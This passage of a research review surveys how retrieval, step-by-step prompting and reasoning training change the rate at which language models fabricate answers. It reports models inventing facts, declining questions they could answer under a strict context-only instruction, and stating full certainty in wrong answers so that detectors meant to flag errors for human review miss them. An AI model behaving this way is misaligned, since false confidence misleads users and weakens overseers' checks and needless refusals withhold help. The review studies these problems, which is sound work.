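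### Errors with enough text and right answers without it

The 115 examples show the effect of sufficient text most clearly because people labelled them. The text was sufficient for 63 and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Sufficient: correct / declined / wrong (%) | Insufficient: correct / declined / wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
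| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

A perfect search would therefore not have removed every error. In some of the remaining mistakes, the model had all the facts but combined them wrongly, for example in a calculation. In others, the document and the answer key differed. Without sufficient text, all four models declined at least half of the questions, but Claude and Gemini invented an answer to more than a third. One question is worth about two points in these groups, so small gaps between models mean little.

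When the text was insufficient, the strongest models did much better on the three larger sets, answering 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Joren and colleagues read through examples to find out why. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess has an even chance of getting right. In others, the text supplied part of the needed information and the model's training supplied the rest. One question asked who first voiced the character in the series that includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text said that this was a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series. Many questions needed no text at all. GPT-4o answered 48% of the HotPotQA questions correctly without any. A rule to decline whenever the text is insufficient would lose all of these correct answers, so the team built a less strict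 filter, which a later section describes.

Rashtchian and Juan write that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. But in the original paper's charts, the first rate covers a whole question set, while the second covers only the questions in that set for which the search had failed. Those questions may well have been harder. The increase is too large to dismiss, but some of it probably comes from comparing different sets of questions.

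### Documents that point the wrong way

Retrieved text can leave out information a model needs, but it can also mislead the model by supplying wrong information. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, RAGuard, to measure the harm from misleading text. It has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and 16,331 Reddit posts. Models had to label each claim true or false, and the prompts warned them that the posts might be unrelated or incorrect.

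To sort the posts, the team showed GPT-4 a claim with a single post and compared its verdict with PolitiFact's. They called the post supporting if the verdicts matched, misleading if they differed, and unrelated if GPT-4 considered the post irrelevant. Nearly three-quarters of the posts were unrelated, 16% were supporting and 11% were misleading.

| Text in the prompt | GPT-4o, correct (%) | o4-mini, correct (%) |
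|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 63.7 |
| One post from a search | 64.8 | 62.8 |
| Five posts from a search | 65.9 | 63.1 |
| Posts already linked to the claim, of all three kinds | 53.2 | 51.9 |
| Misleading posts only | 46.0 | 33.4 |

The test had no option to decline, and any answer other than the two labels counted as incorrect, so any drop in accuracy is an equal rise in errors.

The selection of posts guaranteed some of the dramatic result in the last row. A post counted as misleading because it had already caused GPT-4 to fail, and the other models turned out to have similar weaknesses. Only 788 claims had a misleading post, and those claims may have been harder from the start. The row shows how vulnerable models are to the worst text but gives little indication of how often they receive it.

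The two search rows are closer to ordinary use, and the harm there was small. With this many claims, chance can move a score by nearly two points, so o4-mini's loss of less than one point is weak evidence on its own. But all eight tested models lost accuracy with one retrieved post, which would be unlikely if the posts were harmless. A single-post search returned a misleading post for 21% of claims, and a five-post search did so for 45%. The fall to about 52% with linked posts is harder to explain, since supporting posts outnumbered misleading ones.

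Many of the misleading posts contain no outright falsehood. In one example, the model treated a post about the start of the COVID pandemic as contradicting a claim about 2010. Zeng and colleagues also gave 64 claims to four people. The two with little knowledge of politics did better with the posts than without them, and the two experts did about equally well either way. Four people are too few to show how humans in general compare with the model, but their results suggest that a careful reader could have used the same posts without doing worse.

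### An instruction to use only the passages

In the cases so far, poor text led models to answer when they should have declined. It can also lead them to decline when they should have answered. Fasolino (2026, *In RAG We Trust?*) ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on an ordinary 8 GB computer and asked it 37 questions about well-known subjects, some of them several times. The system prompt told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to write "Not enough information". Each row of the table covers 147 runs, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

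| Passages in the prompt | Correct (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 0 | 16.3 |
| Retrieved for the question | 77.6 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| True but off-topic | 0 | 100 | 0 |

With off-topic passages, the model declined every time, even on questions it could answer from memory. This is evidence against the idea that any text makes a model more willing to answer, at least under so strict an instruction. Passages retrieved by an actual search had a similar but weaker effect. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but replied "Not enough information" with them, because the search had failed to find the answer.

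Retrieval raised both accuracy and fabrication for GPT-4 Turbo on CRAG, but here it lowered both, by 6.1 points each. Retrieval was therefore worthwhile here only for a user who considers a wrong answer worse than the loss of a right one ($\lambda$ above 1).

In the row without passages, Fasolino told the model to answer from its own knowledge instead of using only the context, since there was none. The 6-point differences therefore combine the effect of the passages with that of the instruction. Comparing the off-topic row with the retrieved passages avoids this problem because both used the same prompt. Still, the test covered only one small model and 37 questions, and a larger model might follow the instruction less literally.

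The instruction also did not protect against passages that were on topic but false. When Fasolino altered the retrieved text, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower to Madrid, the model lost 36% of its previously correct answers with one altered passage and 72% with three. Many of the lost answers became abstentions, but 11% to 24% of all answers repeated the planted error, depending on the number of altered passages. Some of these answers also included a statement that the context was insufficient.

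### Tests in medicine

Medical questions combine these conditions, because the sources vary in quality and a refusal may be the best answer. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, built chatbots for cancer patients in Japan. One version answered from the website of the national Cancer Information Service, one from Google results and one from the model's training alone. All had the same instruction to admit when they didn't know. Half of the 62 questions had answers on the official website. The other half were based on posts from a public question forum and had no answers there. The table shows how many questions the GPT-4 versions answered and how many answers contained fabricated or harmful content.

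| GPT-4 with | On the official site (31): answered / fabricated | Not on the site (31): answered / fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 31 / 12 | 31 / 11 |
| Google results | 14 / 2 | 16 / 6 |
| Official cancer pages | 22 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With the official pages, GPT-4 fabricated nothing and declined every question that the site did not cover. It also declined 9 questions that the site did cover. On the uncovered questions, the version with Google results had fewer fabrications than the version without documents, 6 instead of 11, but only because it answered fewer of them. Of the answers it gave, 38% contained fabrications, about the same as the 35% without documents. For instance, both versions recommended turkey tail mushrooms as effective against cancer, a claim without good evidence. Nishisako and colleagues suspect that the search results contained misinformation, though they did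 not check the pages.

Gaps in the supplied documents also explain most of the hallucinations that remained with retrieval in a study of patients' questions before medical procedures. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* reports hallucinations in 15 of 39 answers from ChatGPT alone and in 5 of 52 with retrieval. In 4 of those 5, the documents contained nothing that answered the question.

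*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* also counted the new errors that came with the documents. A model checked the same 213 prescriptions with and without drug information in the prompt. It fabricated something about 42 prescriptions without the information and 10 with it. Adding the information removed the fabrications from 33 prescriptions and introduced one in a prescription that had none before. Eight of those 10 errors were about drug interactions, mostly for patients on three or more drugs, where the model had to combine several package inserts.

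The best-controlled comparison, *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026), tested five newer models on 50 questions about the German guideline for mouth cancer, with and without passages from the guideline. An automated judge, blinded to which answers used the passages, found hallucinations in 42% of answers without them and 4% of answers with them. For GPT-5, the rate fell from 28% to 4%. The judge's accuracy scores rose clearly for the three weaker models but not significantly for GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3.2, so the passages reduced fabricated details even where answers were already mostly right.

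Conditions were close to ideal, because the guideline supplied both the passages and the reference answers, and the search found the right reference among its top five passages 92% of the time. The absolute rates are also uncertain. In an earlier round, human reviewers found hallucinations in only 1.3% of the answers from plain Mistral, but the judge later put the rate at 36%. Vollmer and colleagues rely on the later figures because the reviewers could nearly always tell which answers had used the guideline. The reduction is better supported than the absolute rates, since it occurred in all five models and remained after the team adjusted for the shorter answers that retrieval produced.

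A large gain can also come from the instructions that accompany the documents. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 150 questions about recovery after surgery. Its accuracy was 68% without retrieval and 91.3% with it. The retrieval version also had instructions about safety and refusal, while the plain version received only the question. Of the 150 questions, 30 were off-topic questions that the model was meant to refuse, and 20 described emergencies. On the clinical questions alone, retrieval was not significantly better than the plain model.

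Not every clinical result favours retrieval. Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, tested how well three commercial models identify which patients need antibiotics to prevent a heart infection. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Re* (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026), a letter about the study, report that retrieval lowered the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and left the third model's about the same. Mourão and Juliasse sensibly attribute such a result to the whole system of prompt, search settings and model. The same prompt text had different effects on different models. Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more fabrication, as the Llama experiment showed.

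In a conversation, the prompt usually also includes the earlier exchanges. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, gave a clinical retrieval system the same query 100 times at each of several conversation lengths. It hallucinated in 5% of the runs with no earlier conversation and in 40% after ten exchanges. One query is weak evidence for a general rate, but most of the other clinical tests here asked each question without any earlier conversation, so they could not have detected this problem.

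### Legal research tools

Lawyers were early buyers of retrieval systems, which some vendors advertised as free of hallucinations. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues, a team led from Stanford, tested that claim with just over 200 legal questions. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of them, compared with about 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and about 17% for both Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI refused or gave otherwise incomplete answers to more than 60%.

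Those rates describe products of early 2024, and the vendors have changed their models since. In a later experiment, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with a retrieval tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview or with no AI. Students using Vincent AI had about as many hallucinations in their submitted work as those with no AI, while o1-preview introduced some more. The students could catch mistakes before handing in their work, so this result doesn't show that the retrieval tool itself made no errors.

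### How often the search has to succeed

A short calculation shows how the quality of the search, the instruction and the model's habit of declining combine. Let $s$ be the share of questions for which the search finds sufficient text. Let $e_s$ be the error rate on those questions, $e_i$ the error rate on the others and $w_0$ the model's error rate with no documents at all. Retrieval reduces fabrication if

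$$s\,e_s + (1-s)\,e_i < w_0$$

When insufficient text causes more errors than sufficient text, this means

$$s > \frac{e_i - w_0}{e_i - e_s}$$

The hand-labelled examples of Joren and colleagues give values for two of these terms. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, $e_s$ was 14.3% and $e_i$ was 40.4%. If a model with these rates were wrong on 37% of questions without documents, as GPT-4 was in the cancer test, the search would need to succeed only 13% of the time to reduce fabrication. If it were wrong on 20%, the search would need to succeed 78% of the time. If it were wrong on only 13.5%, like the cautious GPT-4 Turbo on CRAG, even a perfect search would not help, because 14.3% is higher. These examples mix models and question sets, so they illustrate the relationship and do not predict how any particular system would perform. But they make it less surprising that retrieval helped the cancer chatbots,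 which answered every question when they had no documents, and hurt GPT-4 Turbo.

A better search raises $s$, while the instruction mostly affects $e_i$. Fasolino's strict prompt reduced $e_i$ to zero for off-topic passages, and the official-site chatbots also reached zero on questions the site didn't cover. If $e_i$ is zero, even a mediocre search reduces fabrication, provided that the text it finds is true. However, a model that follows such an instruction to the letter loses accuracy, because it also withholds answers it could have got right from memory.

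## What does asking a model to think step by step change?

Unlike a retrieval prompt, a step-by-step prompt gives the model no new facts, so any improvement must come from better use of what the model learned in training or already has in its context. It also makes the model write more statements, any of which can be false. The prompt's effect is clearest in non-reasoning models, because reasoning models write out steps anyway.

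### How written steps can help

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so if its first token is "Yes" or "No", it has to settle the question in one round of computation. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of this limit in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of one-way flights connects two cities. With a plain prompt, ChatGPT and GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT got 60.1% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83.4% wrong.

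The wrong answers came with invented reasons. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime, then claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). In a separate conversation, it correctly denied that 13 is a factor. Zhang and colleagues call it snowballing when a model writes a false claim that fits an earlier mistake but rejects the same claim when asked about it alone. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false reasons when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

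Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt makes the model write out its reasoning before its answer. This cut the error rate to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. The exact rates depend on the test, because the right answer was always yes for the questions about primes and always no for those about senators and flights. A balanced set of questions would probably have shown a smaller change. But errors fell sharply on almost every kind of question, as one would expect if the models had needed to work through intermediate steps before answering.

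Written steps can help even when there is nothing to calculate. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) looked at simple factual questions and found two reasons why models recall more with reasoning turned on. The extra tokens give the model more rounds of computation, regardless of their content. Writing down related facts also makes the right answer more likely to follow. For example, a model asked who composed a film's music might first write the director's name and the film's year, which may both have appeared near the composer's name in its training text. But inventing one of these related facts makes the model more likely to invent its final answer too.

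### How a false step spreads

Suppose someone asks whether the author of *Frankenstein* lived to see the first telephone call. A step-by-step answer might read:

> Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*. She died in 1881. Alexander Graham Bell made the first telephone call in 1876. 1881 is later than 1876, so yes, she was still alive.

Shelley died in 1851, so the correct answer is no. The only wrong step is the one that gives the date of her death as 1881. The later steps follow logically from that date, and once it is in the text, "yes" is by far the most natural conclusion. A bare "Yes" would have been just as wrong, but it would not have given the reader a false date to repeat.

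ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake in one of the flight puzzles. It listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then chose the one that did not exist. GPT-4 made 55 snowballed errors with the step-by-step prompt, down from 1,086 with the plain one. Those 55 were 95% of its few remaining errors, whereas snowballing had accounted for 87% of its errors with the plain prompt.

A longer answer also has more places to go wrong. If an answer relies on $k$ facts and the model gets each one right with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

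$$q^k$$

With $q = 95\%$ and five facts, that is 77%, so nearly a quarter of such answers would contain at least one false claim.

In practice, a claim is more likely to be unsupported when the claim before it is unsupported. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long factual answers by Qwen3 models of several sizes. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 29% of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 50% of those that followed an unsupported claim, a share 1.71 times as high. In the smallest model, the share was 74% after a supported claim and about 80% after an unsupported one. The larger model therefore fabricated less overall, but its fabrications were more clustered.

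Some of that clustering could occur because a model gets many things wrong on hard topics. Chakrabarti tested this explanation and found that the pattern remained in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. In a second test, Chakrabarti used a stronger model as a reference to adjust the weaker model's token probabilities between one false claim and the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second fabrications, which is good evidence that the text already written causes some of the later errors. These were long answers to ordinary prompts, so the rates may differ in step-by-step solutions, but there too the model continues from its own text.

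### Do written steps replace refusals?

A step-by-step prompt could turn refusals into answers, some of which would be false. With a plain prompt, a model can open with "I don't know," but it is much less likely to say this after writing four confident sentences about the subject.

This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it when only the prompt changes. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A scoring model rated how truthful and how informative each answer was, with answers such as "I have no comment" counting as uninformative. A simple step-by-step instruction raised informativeness by about 3 points for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Truthfulness stayed level for Llama and rose by 2 points for Mistral. The models may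 have evaded slightly fewer questions, but they did not become less truthful.

Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, found the opposite of what the theory predicts. They gave six models 2,900 multiple-choice questions, each with an option that read "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half of the questions, they replaced the right answer with a wrong one, which made "I Don't Know/None of the above" the correct choice. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results with a plain prompt and with a step-by-step prompt, calculated from the published rates. The first column cannot exceed 50% because half of the questions had no right answer among the other options.

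| Questions | Found the right answer (%) | Chose "I don't know/none" (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about people and works) | 45.6 → 44.8 | 45.9 → 52.4 | 8.5 → 2.8 |
| MMLU (school and professional exams) | 38.5 → 40.4 | 14.2 → 21.7 | 47.3 → 37.9 |
| Carnatic music (a South Indian tradition) | 24.0 → 20.1 | 20.3 → 53.5 | 55.7 → 26.4 |

With step-by-step prompting, wrong answers fell on all three question sets. On Carnatic music, where GPT-4 Turbo was weakest, they fell by more than half, while right answers fell by 4 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also declined to answer more often on PopQA, 24.2% of the time instead of 8.1%.

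However, a model can pick "none of the above" either because it has ruled out the four named answers or because it doesn't know the answer. An open question has no list of answers to rule out. The result therefore shows that steps help a model reject bad options, but not what happens when the model must volunteer a refusal. Training a model to reason is different from prompting it to think step by step. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that such training lowered abstention by 24% on average.

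### Where accuracy rises

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough early survey of the benefits, collected 1,218 comparisons of step-by-step and direct prompts from 110 papers. Step-by-step prompts raised average performance by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average was 56.1 with direct prompts and 56.8 with step-by-step prompts.

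Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets had similar results. The largest gain on a set of school arithmetic problems was 66.9 points, while accuracy on common sense and reading comprehension questions changed little or not at all. On MMLU, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

Sprague and colleagues then asked which part of the work the steps improve. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. They compared three ways of getting an answer from the plan: the model gave the answer at once, the model worked through the plan step by step, or ordinary software ran the plan. Having a plan accounted for little of the gain on many of the tests. Working through it helped much more, and running it with software usually helped most. So written steps mainly help models carry out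 calculations.

Analysis tasks such as matching a patient to a trial rule or judging what a contract implies involve some logic but usually little arithmetic, so the survey gives no reason to expect a gain of 12 points on them. It also measured only accuracy, not whether the steps were true.

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School repeated the comparison on newer models. They asked each of the 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, physics and chemistry, 25 times with each prompt. Among the models without reasoning training, average accuracy rose most for Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5 points) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.7). The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant.

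Repeated trials showed that written steps can make a model less consistent, which a single run would have missed. The share of questions that a model answered correctly all 25 times rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell by 17.2 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Consistency can fall even when average accuracy rises. Suppose that with a direct prompt, a model gets one question right every time and another wrong every time, for an average of 50%. With written steps, it gets the first right 23 times out of 25 and the second 10 times. The average rises to 66%, but there is now no question that the model always gets right. Meincke and colleagues conclude that the steps help on hard questions and introduce occasional errors on easy ones. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3 models, whose thinking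 mode corrected some wrong answers to trivia questions but also replaced some right answers with wrong ones.

Telling reasoning models to think step by step added little. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while responses took 20% to 80% longer. For the other models, much of the apparent benefit came from comparing the instruction with a direct prompt that told them to answer without any explanation or thinking. Without that restriction, many of the models wrote out some brief reasoning anyway. A user who adds "think step by step" to an ordinary question can therefore expect smaller gains than those measured against the direct prompt.

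### Is a vague prompt a fair baseline?

The choice of comparison matters even more in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025), which tested five open models, including LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 67B, with five types of prompt. It reports factual or logical errors in 18.1% of answers with step-by-step prompts and 38.3% with vague ones.

The two prompts in that comparison differ in much more than the written steps. The category's full name is "vague or misleading", and its sample prompt is "Can you tell me more about the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva?" This prompt contains a false belief and asks no precise question. The sample step-by-step prompt leads the model from Zurich to Switzerland and then states that the capital is Bern. If the other prompts resembled these two, the step-by-step prompts gave the model the correct answer,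 while the vague or misleading ones gave it a wrong one.

A fair baseline would be the same clear question without the request for steps. The study included three such prompts: a plain question, a question after a few solved examples, and a question with instructions to be concise and correct. Its text gives no separate rates for these, but the five models' overall hallucination rates, which average 27.1%, allow a rough estimate. If that average covers all five prompt types equally, the three clear prompts without steps would have averaged about 26%. The benefit of the step-by-step prompts would then be about 8 points instead of 20.

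Even the smaller figure is uncertain. Anh-Hoang and colleagues describe the step-by-step reduction as significant, but they write in the caption of another chart that the type of prompt changes the hallucination rate only weakly. They also report results for GPT-4 but list it among the models they did not evaluate. Their most useful finding may be the qualitative observation that asking for steps sometimes produced a longer and more elaborate wrong answer when the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

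### Fewer errors, but harder to spot

Some developers run a hallucination detector on a model's answers and send the suspicious ones to a person. Many detectors rely on signs of uncertainty in the model itself, such as low token probabilities or different answers to the same question, and use no outside facts. Cheng and colleagues tested whether step-by-step prompts weaken those signs.

The first experiment used multiple-choice questions, with the probability of the chosen option as a simple detector of wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, writing out steps raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.6%. The model's probabilities also became more concentrated on a single option, including when that option was wrong. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, fell from 80.0 to 76.1. A perfect detector scores 100 and a coin toss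 scores 50.

The main experiment combined four models, four datasets, three kinds of step-by-step prompt, eight detectors and two ways of grading the answers. Detection got worse in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. Chance alone would produce a drop in about half of them, so the overall effect is modest, but it varied greatly between detectors. The table shows five of the detectors. The last column is the average change for Llama 3.1 8B with the simplest step-by-step prompt, across three sets of factual questions and both ways of grading. Both result columns are calculated from the published scores.

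| Detector | What it uses | Combinations where it got worse | Change in AUROC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized certainty | The model's own statement of how sure it is | 42 of 54 reported | -7.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | The model's verdict on whether its other answers support this one | 68 of 96 | -5.9 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the answer's tokens were | 64 of 96 | -2.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, comparison version | Contradictions between 20 answers to the same question | 56 of 96 | +0.3 |
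| EigenScore | Differences in meaning between 15 answers | 48 of 96 | -1.9 |

Scores fell most for the detectors that ask the model to judge itself. On PopQA, with answers graded by matching words, the score for verbalized certainty fell from 76.8 to 65.1. In one example, a model gave a wrong answer when asked for Walter Matthau's first film. A step-by-step prompt led it to add that it was relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still gave a warning, because 3 of 15 attempts differed from the rest and named the correct film, *The Kentuckian*.

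Part of the decline may come from a change in which errors remain. If writing out steps corrects the mistakes a model was unsure about, the remaining mistakes will be the confident ones, and any detector based on confidence will do worse on them, even if the steps didn't make the model more confident in any wrong answer. In the Matthau example, the model's confidence in a wrong answer did rise, but one example can't establish how common that is.

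Snowballing, in which one fabrication leads to another, could add to the problem. Chakrabarti tested a detector based on semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Its scores were about 30% lower for fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than for the first in a run. By then the model had already begun a false story, so its repeated answers agreed with one another.

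For someone who relies on a detector, the quantity that matters is the share of errors that get through:

$$\text{undetected errors} = w \times m$$

where $w$ is the share of wrong answers and $m$ is the share of those that the detector misses. On MMLU, written steps cut Llama's wrong answers from 19.2% to 8.4%. The detector would have to miss 2.3 times as large a share of them to cancel that gain, which is unlikely given a drop of only 4 points in its score. On PopQA, wrong answers fell only from 69.7% to 65.0%, so a 7% relative increase in the miss rate would be enough. With verbalized certainty as the detector, the step-by-step prompt could well have let more false answers through than the plain one.

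## Do models trained to reason invent more?

Several early reasoning models gave more false answers than similar models not trained to reason, and they often answered questions they should have declined. Others got more facts right than their non-reasoning counterparts, and longer thinking has had no consistent effect on how much a model invents. How developers train a model therefore seems to matter more than whether it reasons, but no experiment has yet separated these two effects.

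### OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini

The question drew news coverage in April 2025, after OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, a safety report on two new reasoning models, compared them with the earlier o1. Among its tests, PersonQA covers publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA has about 4,000 factual questions with short answers. The first two columns of figures come from OpenAI, and the other two are calculated from them.

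| Test and model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Neither (%) | Correct, out of attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 75 |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 64 |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 43 |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 | 52 |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 | 49 |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 | 20 |

The table treats the correct and wrong rates as shares of all questions, although OpenAI describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. Shares of attempted answers would add up to 100%, and the PersonQA rates don't.

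On PersonQA, o3 gave 12 points more correct answers than o1 and 17 points more wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo made nearly the same trade on CRAG when its prompt included documents. This trade is worthwhile only if $\lambda$, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one, is below about 0.7. OpenAI attributes o3's result to its making more claims overall, both true and false. This is consistent with o3 leaving only 8% of the questions without a right or wrong answer, compared with 37% for o1. But it doesn't explain why o4-mini gave fewer correct answers than o1 and three times as many wrong ones. OpenAI expected that result because smaller models know less about the world.

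o1 had a lower hallucination rate than the two newer models on both tests, but all three are reasoning models, so comparing them can't show what reasoning training does. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, doubted that the PersonQA result deserved dozens of headlines and noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of the test. OpenAI has since retired these models, but their successors and rivals differ just as widely, with AA-Omniscience rates between 4% and 59% among leading models in autumn 2026.

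### DeepSeek-V3 and R1 in three studies

A better test compares a reasoning model with an ordinary model built on the same pretrained base. The Chinese company DeepSeek released such a pair, the ordinary model V3 and the reasoning model R1. Of the three teams that tested them, two found that R1 hallucinated more, and one found that it was more accurate.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models, including this one, on three tests. In two, the models wrote answers and another model judged whether the answers were true. In the third, HaluEval, the models had to pick the correct answer from two candidates. Li and Ng report much more hallucination in the reasoning models on all three tests. However, four of the six reasoning models had learned from R1's written solutions, a method called distillation, rather than through their own reinforcement learning.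 In HaluEval, the model also only chooses between answers it did not write, so the test measures something slightly different from invention.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) looked at long answers to six sets of prompts, such as requests for biographies. A program split each answer into claims and checked them against Google results. Factual precision is the share of claims that the results supported.

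| Model | Factual precision (%) | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4 | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7 | 27.0 |

QwQ behaved somewhat as OpenAI says o3 did, making more true claims and more false ones. Dividing the two columns suggests very roughly 5 more supported claims per answer and 20 more unsupported ones. R1, by contrast, made fewer supported claims than V3, and a larger share of its claims were unsupported. On the biographies, R1 averaged 19 supported claims per answer with a precision of 31.8%, compared with 24 and 39.8% for V3. A greater readiness to make claims can't fully explain R1's result, because it would have raised the number of true claims too.

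A GPT-4o judge, which compared how well answers followed the instructions but didn't check the facts, still preferred QwQ's answers to those of QwQ's counterpart 68% of the time, and R1's to those of R1's counterpart 55% of the time. A reader who doesn't check the facts might make the same choice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that no people checked the grading.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the favourable result in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* They used SimpleQA and about 18,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, without its supporting passages. R1 scored higher than V3 on both, with 28.5% against 23.8% on SimpleQA and 79.0% against 76.8% on TriviaQA.

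All three findings could be true. Yao and colleagues report only correct answers, not abstentions. If R1's abstention rate on SimpleQA was at least 5 points lower than V3's, R1 gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones, as o3 did on PersonQA. A short question also requires only one fact, while a biography gives the model dozens of chances to add a false one. R1 may well be better at finding a particular fact but more likely to invent details it doesn't know.

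### Complete and partial training

Yao and colleagues tested 12 pairs of non-reasoning and reasoning models in all, and think differences in training explain why some reasoning models improved and others got worse. In the complete two-stage process, the model first learns from written examples of long reasoning, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct final answers. Some developers skip one stage. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the non-reasoning model to the reasoning model, calculated from the published scores.

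| Training | Pairs | SimpleQA (points) | TriviaQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | -2.1 | -18.5 |
| Examples only | 5 | -2.6 | -4.0 |

All four models with complete training improved on both tests, though most gains were small. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero had the largest loss, falling from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA.

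Some of these losses come from repetition or from answers that contradict the model's reasoning, rather than from invention. When Yao and colleagues asked DeepMath-Zero, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, it repeated one invented quotation in its reasoning until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. They found such loops in 15% to 18% of its wrong outputs. In under 5%, the answer contradicted the reasoning. Another model made the same kind of error when it settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers and then answered Fred Hager. The answer key also says Keppard, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's. Most of DeepMath-Zero's wrong outputs showed neither problem.

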